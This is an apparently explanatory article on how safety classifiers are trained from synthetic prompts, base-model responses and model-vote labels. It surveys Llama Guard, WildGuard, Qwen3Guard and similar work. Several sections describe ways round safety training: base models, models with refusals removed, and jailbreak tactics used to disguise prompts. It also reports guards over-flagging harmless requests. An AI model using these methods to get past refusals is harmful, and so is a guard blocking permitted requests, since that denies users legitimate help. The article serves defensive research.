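# Building guard-model training data from synthetic prompts, base-model responses and model-vote labels

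## What a guard model is and why its training data is hard to get

A guard model is a classifier that labels text going into or coming out of an AI system as safe or unsafe. It is separate from the model it protects. For example, a company that runs a chatbot can have a guard model check each user's message before the chatbot answers, or check the answer before the user sees it. The company's software then blocks the text, adds a warning or lets it through. Most recent guard models are fairly small language models that their developers have trained further on thousands of labelled examples. People used to write and label most of those examples, but increasingly language models write the requests, answer them and label the results, while people check a small sample.

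*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), from Meta, set the pattern for guard models. Its model takes in a set of written rules, a conversation and an instruction about which side of the conversation to judge. It outputs either "safe" or "unsafe", and adds codes for the broken rules if the text is unsafe. The probability of the first word also serves as a score, so an operator can choose how strict to be. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, works in much the same way. Its technical report (Qwen, 2025) is the fullest public description of how to make a guard model's training data mostly with models.

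### Judging the request and judging the answer

Prompt classification means judging whether the user's request is harmful, and response classification means judging whether the model's answer is. Older tools for moderating online posts did not distinguish between the two, and Inan and colleagues believed they were the first to treat them as separate tasks.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a mild example. A user asks how to get onto a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. The model declines but offers to help if the user is locked out of their own network. The request is harmful and the response is safe, so a single label for the whole exchange would be wrong about one of them.

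Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, trained their guard to detect refusals separately from harm, because harm labels cannot show when a model refuses too much. If someone asks how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), a helpful answer and a needless refusal would both be labeled harmless.

The label on a prompt often disagrees with the label on the response. Mishra and colleagues put about 6,000 prompts to seven openly available models and collected 41,944 pairs of prompt and response. The two labels agreed on 50.46% of the pairs, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About 53% of the prompts were labelled "malicious", but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful. Part of this gap comes from the definition of "malicious". In two of the four collections that supplied the prompts, it means an attempt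 to override the model's instructions, which need not be a request for anything dangerous. But most of the disagreement came from safe answers to prompts labelled malicious, and it persisted when two people did the labelling.

The result also depended heavily on which model answered. For 509 of the prompts, at least one of the seven models gave a harmful response, but all seven did so for only 18. Every response in a training set therefore needs its own label, which can't be copied from the prompt or from another model's answer to the same prompt.

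### The rules, and three kinds of model

A safety policy is the set of written rules that define which content counts as unsafe. Qwen3Guard's policy has eight categories that apply to both prompts and responses: violence, non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, and copyright violation. A ninth category, for prompts only, covers jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to bypass its restrictions. The policy also has three severity levels, "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". Content is "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on the context or on whose rules apply.

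Other developers define harm differently. Llama Guard's policy had six categories of harm, WildGuard's data covers 13, and there is no standard list. Even with a shared list, developers could disagree about how to label a prompt. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) points out that a prompt about same-sex marriage may call for different labels in Singapore and Taiwan, though people speak Mandarin in both. The Qwen team found that existing datasets conflict more over prompts than over responses. It suggests this is because some dataset builders let borderline requests through and trust the protected model to answer well, while others prefer to block them. A guard learns whichever approach its training labels follow.

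The method also relies on three kinds of language model, which differ in how far their training has gone:

- A base model has been through pretraining only, in which it learns to predict text. Nobody has yet trained it to follow instructions or to refuse.
- A safety-trained model follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Public chatbots are nearly all of this kind.
- A helpful-only model follows instructions, but its developers have left out the training to refuse, or someone has removed the effect afterwards.

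### Precision, recall and F1

Developers usually report a guard's quality as an F1 score, which combines two simpler measures. Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe examples that the guard flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a guard can't get a good score by flagging everything or almost nothing.

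Suppose 500 of 1,000 examples are unsafe. The guard flags 450 of the unsafe examples and wrongly flags 50 of the safe ones, making 500 flags in all. Precision is 0.9 because 450 of the 500 flags are correct. Recall is also 0.9 because the guard flagged 450 of the 500 unsafe examples. F1 is therefore 0.9 as well.

That score belongs to the guard and the test set together. Suppose the same guard, still catching 90% of unsafe examples and wrongly flagging 10% of safe ones, ran over the responses that Mishra and colleagues collected, where 1,535 of 41,944 are harmful. It would catch about 1,380 harmful responses and wrongly flag about 4,040 safe ones. Precision would drop to roughly 0.25 and F1 to 0.40, with no change in the guard at all. (Plain accuracy would be more misleading still: a guard that never flagged anything would be right 96% of the time.)

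Published scores mostly come from test sets much closer to an even split between safe and unsafe text. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on a benchmark in which 57% of the prompts and 45% of the final responses are unsafe. The best F1 was 91.2% on prompts, from PolyGuard-8B, and 86.1% on responses, from YuFeng-XGuard-8B. The largest Qwen3Guard model scored 88.4% and 83.6%, and the original Llama Guard 39.9% and 34.7%. Three language models voted to set most of the correct labels, so the scores partly measure agreement with other models. The share of unsafe responses is high partly because two of the four models that answered the prompts had their refusals edited out.

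### Why examples are scarce

Unsafe responses are rare in the logs of deployed chatbots. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's models produced disallowed content in live ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5.4, across nine categories, the rate ranged from 3.7 per 100,000 responses for self-harm to 110.2 for sexual content. At the self-harm rate, a developer would have to screen about 27 million responses to find 1,000 examples. These figures exclude business customers, temporary chats and users who had not agreed to share their data, and another model did the grading, so the rate elsewhere may well be higher. Even at ten times the self-harm rate, a developer would have to screen 2.7 million responses. The logs are also available only to the company that runs the chatbot.

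Public chat logs exist, and the older ones seem to contain more harmful content. In *WildChat* (2024), a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, automatic tools flagged 10.46% of user turns and 6.58% of chatbot turns as toxic. These rates are only loosely comparable with OpenAI's figures, because toxic language is not the same as a breach of a safety policy and a turn counted as toxic if either of two tools flagged it. The toxic share of chatbot turns also fell after the spring of 2023. A guard trained on this collection would learn from conversations with models that few people still use.

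Ordinary users send few harmful requests, though in some collections these are still more common than harmful answers. Chu and colleagues began with 21,012 different prompts that people had sent to a Taiwanese assistant. Automatic screening picked out 930 for human labelling, and the labellers judged 48 of them unsafe, about one in 440 of the original prompts. The screening may have missed other unsafe prompts. To get more, the team had a language model without the usual refusals rewrite safe prompts into unsafe ones. Human annotators accepted 633 of the results, thirteen times the number found in the real conversations.

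Asking an ordinary chatbot to write unsafe answers also produces few of them, because safety training is meant to prevent them. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, between 1.5% and 6.2% of responses were harmful, depending on the model, even though more than half the prompts had been labelled malicious.

Someone then has to label the collected data. For the dataset in *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), 12 annotators directed by the chip company NVIDIA produced 86,736 labels, at least three for each item, and auditors rechecked 10–15% of every batch. Those labels covered whole conversations, so the researchers still needed language models to work out which responses were harmful. Giving each item in a dataset the size of Qwen3Guard's three human labels would take about 3.6 million labels, roughly 41 times as many. The reading is slow, and it is distressing because the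 categories include suicide, threats and sexual content involving children. Trained annotators also still disagree, about a quarter of the time in the AEGIS2.0 dataset.

### From 14,000 examples to 1.19 million

The first datasets were small, and people labelled every example. For Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took opening messages that people had written to provoke Anthropic's models into bad behaviour, and replaced the original replies with new ones from an internal Llama model. Meta's red team, staff who attack the company's own models to test them, then labelled each prompt and each response. This gave 13,997 examples, a quarter of which were used for testing. Some categories had few prompts. Criminal planning had 3,915, but illegal weapons had 166, and suicide and self-harm had 89.

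Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University worked on a larger scale in *BeaverTails*, starting largely from the same Anthropic collection. They had a small model, Alpaca-7B, answer each prompt several times and hired more than 70 crowdworkers to judge each prompt and answer together. The crowdworkers marked a pair safe if the answer removed the risk in the question. They labelled 99,734 different pairs, built on 16,851 prompts. The headline figure of 333,963 labelled pairs includes repeat labels of the same pair.

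By 2024 the balance had shifted towards model-generated data. Only about 13% of the 86,759 items in WildGuard's training set came from real conversations or human writers. Models produced the rest, and GPT-4 did much of the labelling.

Qwen3Guard's training set has more than 1.19 million examples, 85 times as many as Llama Guard's and about 12 times the number of distinct pairs in BeaverTails. Responses make up 58.8% of it and prompts 41.2%. Chinese is the largest language at 26.6%, followed by English at 21.9% and Korean at 9.9%. Indonesian, Russian, Japanese and Arabic have about 5% each, and German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Thai about 3% each. All other languages make up the remaining 4.6% or so. Qwen advertises support for 119 languages and dialects, so the guard's performance in most of them must depend on the underlying Qwen3 model's earlier training.

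The total overstates the variety of the data because Qwen machine-translated the original examples into 15 more languages. A bigger training set also doesn't guarantee a better guard model. Ghosh and colleagues trained a guard model on their roughly 34,000 examples, and on average it performed about as well as WildGuard.

Qwen reached that size by having models do most of the work. Language models write prompts for each category of the safety policy, starting from a few seed examples. Other models answer the prompts, with base models supplying unsafe responses that safety-trained models would rarely give. Several language models, called labeller models, then each assign the example a safety label, and a vote decides the final one. Next, Qwen trains new models on one half of the data and uses them to relabel the other half, which corrects mistakes and picks out the controversial cases. Qwen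 checks and tunes the automatic labels against a validation set, a small group of examples labelled by hand.

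## Writing the prompts with a language model

To produce Qwen3Guard's prompts, Qwen first split its safety policy into a taxonomy, a tree of increasingly narrow topics. It then collected seed prompts for each category and used models to write the rest, following Self-Instruct, a procedure with a full public description. Qwen doesn't say how many seed prompts it collected for each category or which models wrote the others.

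### The Self-Instruct loop

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, wanted to train GPT-3 to follow instructions without paying people to write thousands of them. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks to start a pool, and then ran a loop:

1. Draw eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model in earlier rounds.
2. Show them to GPT-3 and have it write new ones.
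3. Compare each new instruction with every instruction in the pool, and drop it if it is too similar to any of them.
4. Add the survivors to the pool and start again.

The similarity measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two sentences share in the same order. "How do I bake a cake?" and "How do I bake a pie?" share five of their six words, which gives a score of 0.83. The cut-off was 0.7, so the second question would be excluded.

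The loop produced 52,445 instructions. One of the authors reviewed 200 of them and judged that 92% described a valid task. Only 54% were fully correct when the inputs and answers were included, but someone writing prompts for a guard needs only the request.

Wang and colleagues also found that when GPT-3 wrote examples for a classification task, it tended to produce examples of one label. For a task about spotting grammatical errors, it mostly wrote correct sentences. To correct this, they chose the label first and had the model write an example to fit it. Guard developers do the same when they ask for an unsafe prompt in a named category. The label is still provisional, since the model may not have followed the instruction.

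### Keywords and paired prompts

A model given only a broad category tends to repeat the same few obvious requests. Qwen therefore drew up a list of keywords for each category and had the model write prompts around one keyword at a time. The list for explosives included the names of several explosives. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) had already used a similar idea, inspired by *Self-Instruct*, in which the instructions to the model specified a topic as well as a type of task.

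If a keyword appears only in unsafe prompts, the guard can learn to react to that word and ignore the rest of the request. Researchers call a pattern a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but isn't the reason for it. Ordinary verbs and sentence patterns can become shortcuts too.

Qwen's remedy was to write unsafe and safe prompts in pairs with similar wording. Its example pairs a question about how to make a weapon with "How to make a cake".

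Suppose 100 training prompts contain "how to make" and 95 of them are unsafe. A guard that flagged every prompt with that phrase would be right 95 times out of 100, so training would reward it for relying on the phrase. If each of the 95 unsafe prompts also had a safe partner containing the phrase, there would be 95 unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones, and flagging them all would be right less than half the time. To do better, the guard would have to use the rest of the prompt.

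The cake example stops "how to make" from being a clue that a prompt is harmful, but the weapon's name remains one. The guard could still flag a history student's prompt that mentions the same weapon, unless other safe prompts in the training data contain the word.

Self-Instruct's similarity filter can also remove one prompt from a pair. The two prompts in Qwen's example share four of their five words and score 0.8, so the original filter would have discarded one of them. A developer who wants close pairs has to exempt them from the filter or loosen it.

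### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

WildGuard dealt more directly with alarming words. For the harmful prompts, Rao and colleagues listed narrow topics by hand under each category, such as body shaming and discrimination against immigrants under stereotypes. They gave GPT-4 one topic at a time, with a definition of the category, and asked it for specific requests that a real user might make. They then removed near-duplicates by comparing three-word sequences.

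GPT-4 also wrote two kinds of harmless prompts for contrast. The first kind looks dangerous and follows ten patterns from XSTest, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests. Some use a violent word in an innocent sense, as in "How do I smash a ball in tennis?" Others ask for private details about fictional people, such as Captain Ahab's social security number. The second kind discusses a sensitive subject in an acceptable way. One prompt touches on copyright by asking about writing a sequel to a favourite book for a class.

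The team also disguised many prompts as jailbreaks. It extracted tactics from real chatbot conversations and used combinations of two to seven of them to rewrite both harmful and harmless prompts, so the disguise does not reveal the label. Among the training items without a response, 11,289 are disguised harmful prompts and 11,411 are disguised harmless ones. The undisguised prompts are less balanced, with 10,451 harmful and 3,086 harmless.

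The disguised data made a clear difference. Without it, WildGuard's F1 on disguised prompts in its own test set fell from 85.5% to 77.1%.

### Generating prompts from a constitution

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules, some describing restricted content and others permitted content. The constitution for chemical weapons, for instance, restricts obtaining certain chemicals but permits explaining school chemistry or the properties of household products.

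A helpful-only model writes queries for the rules on both allowed and prohibited content. The team filters out refusals, then expands the data by paraphrasing and translating the queries and adding jailbreak techniques. The team can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new queries.

To test the effect of the harmless rules, the team trained classifiers with and without the data generated from them. Both training sets included the same pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the harmless rules improved robustness against jailbreaks by more than 40%.

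Harmless examples help a guard catch attacks, probably because the team set its thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false alarms below a limit. A guard that can't distinguish school chemistry from weapons chemistry gives both a high score. The team then has to raise the threshold until the schoolwork gets through, which also lets some attacks through.

A second experiment split the harmless data into three groups: harmless chemistry, other harmless subjects, and harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as planning a bank robbery. The last group counts as harmless here because the guard is meant to detect only harmful chemistry. Removing any group made the classifiers worse, and no single group mattered most for both prompts and responses. Large amounts of random safe text are therefore a poor substitute for examples that show where the rules stop applying.

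The classifiers still had trouble with difficult chemistry. They wrongly flagged 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, compared with 1.5% of those in MMLU, a broad and much easier exam-style test. Larger classifiers generally did better on difficult questions. In preliminary experiments, the team also reduced false alarms by finding subjects that an earlier version blocked too often, adding them to the rules that define harmless content, and retraining.

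### A constitution that marks the boundary

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, extends this approach from one narrow danger to a full range of harms. HaloGuard is an openly available guard that judges only prompts. Its constitution has 46 files, 29 on harmful subjects and 17 on ordinary ones, and divides these subjects into 2,940 subcategories.

For each harmful subcategory, the constitution also lists words that harmful requests share with legitimate ones, and the legitimate requests that a guard would most easily mistake for harmful ones. For arson, these requests include questions about investigating fires and detecting accelerants afterwards. The developers then write a harmless counterpart for each harmful subcategory, which keeps the subject and vocabulary but has one of nine legitimate purposes, such as history, journalism, law or detection.

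The three projects' safe prompts therefore rule out different shortcuts:

| Project | What the safe prompt shares with unsafe ones | What differs | Example of the safe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Sentence pattern | The thing requested | How to make a cake |
| Rao and colleagues, first kind | An alarming word or form | Its meaning | How to smash a ball in tennis |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | Subject and vocabulary | The purpose | How investigators detect accelerants |

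The more closely a harmless prompt resembles its harmful counterpart, the easier it is to mislabel one of them. A supposedly harmless prompt that includes real instructions would teach the guard that unsafe content is safe. HaloGuard's developers have a model check each prompt against the constitution and rewrite those that drift from it. Sharma and colleagues had the same problem when they generated jailbreak attempts automatically. The supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories, so the team left that data out of its later chemical-weapons classifiers.

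HaloGuard's dataset has 1,259,451 prompts, slightly more than Qwen3Guard's prompts and responses together. Harmful prompts make up 35.0%, harmless prompts near a boundary 47.9%, and everyday prompts 17.2%. All versions of a prompt, including its harmless counterpart and its translations, are kept together in either the training set or the test set, so that the guard isn't tested on a variant of a prompt it was trained on.

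Across seven public tests of prompt classification, the smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9%, and the 4-billion-parameter model had 92.1%. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports 86.2% for the largest Qwen3Guard model, which has 8 billion parameters, when "controversial" prompts are counted as unsafe in every test. Qwen reports 90.0% for the same model by choosing, for each test, whether to count them as unsafe or safe. This method favors Qwen3Guard, since an operator can't pick the better setting after seeing the answers. The smaller HaloGuard model leads by 4.7 points under the first method and 0.9 under the second, which is still impressive for a model a tenth of the size.

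It is hard to say how much of that lead comes from the paired prompts. HaloGuard's data also borrows phrasing from the training portions of WildGuard, ToxicChat and two Aegis datasets. Four of the seven tests are the test portions of those datasets.

### Do synthetic prompts resemble real ones?

WildGuard offers the clearest evidence that model-written prompts can fall short. Only 1,888 of its training items, about 2%, are prompts from real conversations. Leaving these out lowered F1 by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a test set of real users' prompts, and lowered the average across five public prompt tests by 2.2 points. Leaving out the undisguised synthetic data, more than 31,000 items, lowered that average by 2.5 points.

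On WildGuard's test set, removing the real prompts from the training data lowered the score by only 0.2 points. The prompts in that test came from the same synthetic process as the training data. A developer who relied on this test alone would have concluded that real prompts hardly matter.

Using more models to write the prompts is one way to get more variety. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group, describes guards for AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as running code. Ant Group used 74 open models to generate the training data. All four guards scored at least 94% F1 on synthetic tests made by a similar process, but with different templates and stricter labelling. The largest guard scored 91.29% on prompts adapted from five outside test sets. Those prompts also came from researchers, so the result doesn't show how well the guard would work with ordinary users.

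*HaloGuard 1.0* says the usual fault of synthetic prompts is that they are too grammatical, too explicit and too alike in style. To avoid this, its developers start from an existing prompt, often a real user's, and have the model copy its length, tone and vocabulary. The model uses this style for both the harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart, so that neither looks more artificial.

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, automated the search for signs of artificial writing. Their method, developed at the bank JPMorgan Chase, starts with real harmless queries from an application and a written definition of what the guard should block. Three language models then work in a loop:

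1. A generator writes unsafe queries in the style of the real ones.
2. A discriminator sees one real query and one synthetic query, guesses which is which, and explains its guess.
3. An optimizer uses the explanations to rewrite the generator's instructions. It removes features that gave synthetic queries away and encourages those that fooled the discriminator.

The loop ends when further rewriting brings little improvement, or after a set number of rounds. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other, but in Fence only the written instructions change. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used the guard itself as the discriminator, to generate examples that would be difficult for the guard.

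Lakara and colleagues trained guards for two of the bank's applications and tested them on real queries with human labels. They reported macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. The guard against prompt injection, which means slipping new instructions to a model, scored 0.92 when trained on data from the full loop and 0.86 when trained on data from a single pass through the generator. The guard against off-topic questions scored 0.66 with the full loop and 0.45 with the single pass.

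The second improvement looks larger, but it was measured on only 200 queries, 46 of them unsafe. A guard that called every query safe would have scored 0.44. The guard trained on single-pass data had therefore learned almost nothing from it, and the guard trained on data from the full loop was better but still weak.

Another weakness of Fence's training data is that every safe query is real and every unsafe query is synthetic, so any remaining trace of machine writing reveals the label. The same overlap affected the discriminator inside the loop. When the researchers let its instructions change too, it drifted towards picking out the harmful query instead of the artificial one, so they kept its instructions fixed after that.

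Fence also needs real queries to imitate. A bank has these for its own applications. But *Backprompting* (2025), a paper on guards for health advice, points out that only a few companies have large collections of real prompts and responses, and that these collections are proprietary.

### Collecting prompts instead

The alternative is to use existing prompts. For AEGIS2.0, Ghosh and colleagues selected prompts from four published collections and had models write only the responses. They contrast this with datasets built on synthetic prompts, though the difference is not absolute, since one of their four sources is called AI-Assisted Red-Teaming.

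Collected prompts are scarce in categories that few people wrote about. The AEGIS2.0 team found too few examples of threats and of sexual content involving minors, and its data is mainly in English. A language model can write prompts for a rare category, but someone has to ask for enough of them. Ghosh and colleagues analysed the topics in WildGuard's mostly synthetic data and found little on child sexual abuse, suicide or self-harm.

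Test scores don't show a clear winner either. WildGuard's F1 on prompts was 88.9% on its own test set and 81.9% on AEGIS2.0's, a drop of about seven points. The guard trained on AEGIS2.0 scored 86.8% on its own test set and 82.1% on WildGuard's, a drop of about five. These drops suggest that a guard trained on generated or collected prompts will lose some accuracy on the other kind, but the two datasets also differ in size and in their rules, so this is not a clean comparison. The two methods can also be combined, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest adding synthetic safe prompts that are easy to mistake for unsafe ones.

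### Translating the data

Qwen translated its data because few safety datasets exist in languages other than English. It used its own translation model, Qwen-MT. To check the results, it looked for text that mixed languages, had a language model judge the translations, and had people review a random sample. Qwen doesn't report how many translations passed, and its figures for each language don't separate translated examples from original ones.

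HaloGuard's developers translated their prompts into dozens of languages, but at first they translated only the harmful ones. The guard learned to treat non-Latin scripts as a sign of danger, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The developers then translated both the harmful and the harmless prompt in each pair.

Other failures came from the translating models. Some refused to translate harmful text, and one refusal in Swahili got into the data labelled as a harmless prompt. Others got stuck repeating words, which affected more than 27% of one provider's Yoruba output. The developers added filters for both problems.

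The developers also had a language model check whether each translation of a harmful prompt preserved the original request. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found to be accurate, so they turned it off for Amharic and several other African languages. A model's judgement may therefore be least useful in the languages where developers most need help. This is probably less of a concern for the major languages that dominate Qwen's data.

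Even with these checks, the smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages such as Hindi and Tamil and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 22.1% in English on the same evaluation. The larger model's rates were somewhat lower, at 60.7% for Indic languages and 52.6% for Southeast Asian languages.

*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this to a shortage of harmful examples in those languages, but its figures don't support that explanation. Harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data. They make up even less of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, at 25.4%, yet the smaller model wrongly flagged only 22.5% of safe prompts in those languages. Poor translations or the underlying model's weaker ability in some languages could also be causes, and the published results can't separate these possibilities.

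## Getting unsafe responses from models without safety training

A response classifier must be trained on responses as well as prompts, whereas a prompt classifier needs only prompts. A substantial share of the responses must be harmful, because a guard trained only on safe ones would learn to label every response safe.

The prompt alone is a poor guide to whether a response is safe. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on prompts and responses, then tested them on prompts alone. The F1 of the best one, a version of Llama Guard, fell from 0.81 to 0.13. The other four, which had scored between 0.65 and 0.70, fell to about 0.54, and more than half of what they flagged was safe. A classifier trained on prompts alone might have done better, but it still couldn't tell whether a response was a refusal or a set of instructions.

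Fewer than 1,300 of the 34,946 pairs in the team's training set were harmful. Ordinary training worked poorly on such imbalanced data, so the team tried several corrections, including repeating harmful examples or dropping safe ones until the harmful share reached 20%. These corrections change the proportions but add no new harmful answers, so a developer who needs new ones needs a model that will write them.

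### What a low compliance rate costs

Suppose a model complies with a share p of the harmful requests it receives. On average, a developer then needs 1/p answers for each unsafe response, and for N unsafe responses:

samples needed = N / p

If 2% of a model's responses are unsafe, a developer has to generate 50 responses, on average, to get one unsafe response. With a model whose responses are unsafe 80% of the time, the average is 1.25. To get 100,000 unsafe responses, the developer would have to generate about 5 million responses with the first model and 125,000 with the second.

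Small models need little compute to generate text, so sorting the answers can be the bigger problem. Suppose a labeller model catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 answers from the model that responds unsafely 2% of the time, it would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 98, so about 84% of the examples it marked unsafe would really be safe. Out of 1,000 answers from the model that responds unsafely 80% of the time, it would correctly flag 720 and wrongly flag 20, so under 3% of the examples it marked unsafe would be safe. The same labeller therefore produces a much cleaner set of unsafe examples when the model complies often.

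The formula also assumes that p is the same for every request, but p varies. Mishra and colleagues' harmful responses came from only 509 prompts, and at least 2,669 of the prompts labelled malicious got no harmful answer from any of the seven models. Models from the same family also tended to fail together. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models gave harmful answers and no Llama or Qwen model did. Drawing more samples from safety-trained models would therefore mostly add unsafe answers to requests that their training handles badly, and the guard would get few examples of unsafe answers to requests that those models reliably refuse.

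### Measured compliance rates

Mishra and colleagues' overall rate of about one harmful answer in 27 includes answers to harmless prompts. If every harmful answer was a reply to a prompt labelled malicious, the rate for those prompts was 6.9%, or about one in 14. Getting one unsafe response took between about 16 samples with the largest Gemma model and 67 with the larger Qwen model.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) compared chat models with base models and with models modified to remove refusals. Each of the 14 models received the same 20 harmful requests across nine categories, such as fraud, malware and harassment.

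| Model | Compliance | Samples per complying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 5% | 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 15% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 30% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 38% | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 57% each | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 75% | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 88% | 1.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, chat | 95% | 1.1 |
| Five models with refusals removed | 82–100% | 1.0–1.2 |

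The two base models complied more often than six of the seven chat models, but less often than the seventh, a Mistral model. Using the base model instead of the chat model reduced the average number of samples needed to get one compliant response from 3.3 to 1.1 for Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 1.8 to 1.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are rough because each model was given only 20 requests. A model that complies with 15 out of 20 could have a true compliance rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

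These rates are hard to reconcile with those from the larger experiment. Four chat models were apparently tested in both. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest compliance of the four in Messenger's test (57%) but the lowest rate of harmful answers in the larger experiment (1.7%). Gemma 2 2B had the lowest compliance of the four (15%) but the highest rate of harmful answers (5.3%).

Part of the gap arises because nearly half of Mishra and colleagues' prompts were harmless. The experiments also measured different things. Mishra and colleagues had a language model judge whether each answer went along with a malicious request, while Messenger looked for common refusal phrases in the first 250 characters of each answer. Spot checks supported Messenger's method, but it can't distinguish a harmful answer from an evasive or meaningless one.

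A developer therefore has to allow for answers that neither refuse nor contain anything harmful. If a model complies with a share p of prompts, and a share q of the complying answers are unsafe, collecting N unsafe responses takes N / (p × q) samples. A model that complies 80% of the time, with half of those answers unsafe, needs 2.5 samples per unsafe response, compared with 1.25 if every complying answer were unsafe.

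### How a base model can answer a request

A base model can answer requests because its pretraining text includes many forum threads, interviews and question-and-answer pages. When a prompt looks like the start of such an exchange, the most likely continuation is often an answer. If the request is harmful, a harmful answer can be a likely continuation too.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) tests how much of a model's ability to follow instructions comes from pretraining. The usual way to teach a model to follow instructions is to train it on instructions paired with responses. An, Kim and Kim removed the instructions and trained on the responses alone. A model that follows instructions after this training can't have learned the link between instruction and response from it, so it must already have had the ability.

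Base models are less dependable than chat models. The 2024 blog post *Base LLMs refuse too* describes tests on three base models. The base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked with its chat version's format, but Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense in its own chat format, so the researchers had to change the layout.

Qwen generated unsafe responses with base models including Qwen2.5-72B-Base, which is nine times the size of the largest Qwen3Guard model. The training set also contains responses written by people and by ordinary chat models. Qwen doesn't say how many of the roughly 700,000 responses came from each source, how many were unsafe, or how often the base models complied.

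For AEGIS2.0, Ghosh and colleagues used one base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, to generate every response except a later batch of refusals. That gave them 12,168 pairs for people to label. They found that the model complied with "many harmful user queries" but gave no rate, and they didn't check whether its answers were coherent. They list relying on a single model as a limitation. A guard trained on this data may learn features of Mistral's writing as well as features of unsafe content.

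Ghosh and colleagues chose Mistral partly because its licence allowed them to build a dataset that companies could use commercially. They considered BeaverTails unsuitable because its responses came from Alpaca-7B, which was trained on data from OpenAI's models. They had the same objection to WildGuard's training set, 85% of which they attribute to GPT-4. Developers may therefore have to reject a model that readily complies with unsafe prompts if its terms restrict how they can use its output.

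### Base models refuse too

*Base LLMs refuse too* found that base models refuse many harmful requests. This contradicts the idea that refusal comes from safety training, on which the case for using base models rests. The researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat versions 90%. The researchers counted refusals by looking for common refusal phrases, so they probably missed some by the base models, whose wording varies more.

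If every response that wasn't a refusal had been unsafe, the base models would have needed an average of 1.9 samples per unsafe response and the chat models 10. The base models would have needed only about a fifth as many samples, even though they refused almost half the requests. A bigger worry is that the base models may mainly refuse certain kinds of request, which would leave gaps in the training data.

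One explanation is that recent pretraining text contains chatbot output. People post ChatGPT conversations online, including refusals, and a model trained on those pages learns to answer harmful requests with refusals. Some developers also add such text themselves. A comment under the post quotes Qwen's report on Qwen2, which says that earlier Qwen models generated some of the pretraining data and that the company added instruction examples. If Qwen2.5 was trained the same way, the base model that generated Qwen3Guard's unsafe responses had already learned from the output of safety-trained models.

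But chatbot output can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1 7B, one of the three base models, also refused about half the requests, and its pretraining data predates ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations of its chat version. The researchers called some of these "incompetent refusals", in which the model's answer was that it didn't understand the request or couldn't do the task. One of the researchers suggested in the comments that sentences such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" are very common online.

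Filtering may also contribute. Google removed some unsafe text from Gemma 2's pretraining data, so the model had fewer harmful answers to imitate. The post covers only three models, one of them from before ChatGPT, so it can't separate these causes.

The text surrounding a request also greatly affects how often a base model refuses. In a further test, Pythia 12B, an older model with publicly documented pretraining data, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain layout, though its answers were often nonsense. With an introduction describing a polite and helpful assistant, it refused all of them. A developer who measures a base model's compliance rate in one format therefore can't assume that it holds in another.

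Some developers deliberately teach refusal during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset made from web pages that a classifier rated as significantly harmful. Language models turned each page into a conversation in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant declines and explains why. A base model trained on this text learns to refuse before anyone turns it into a chatbot.

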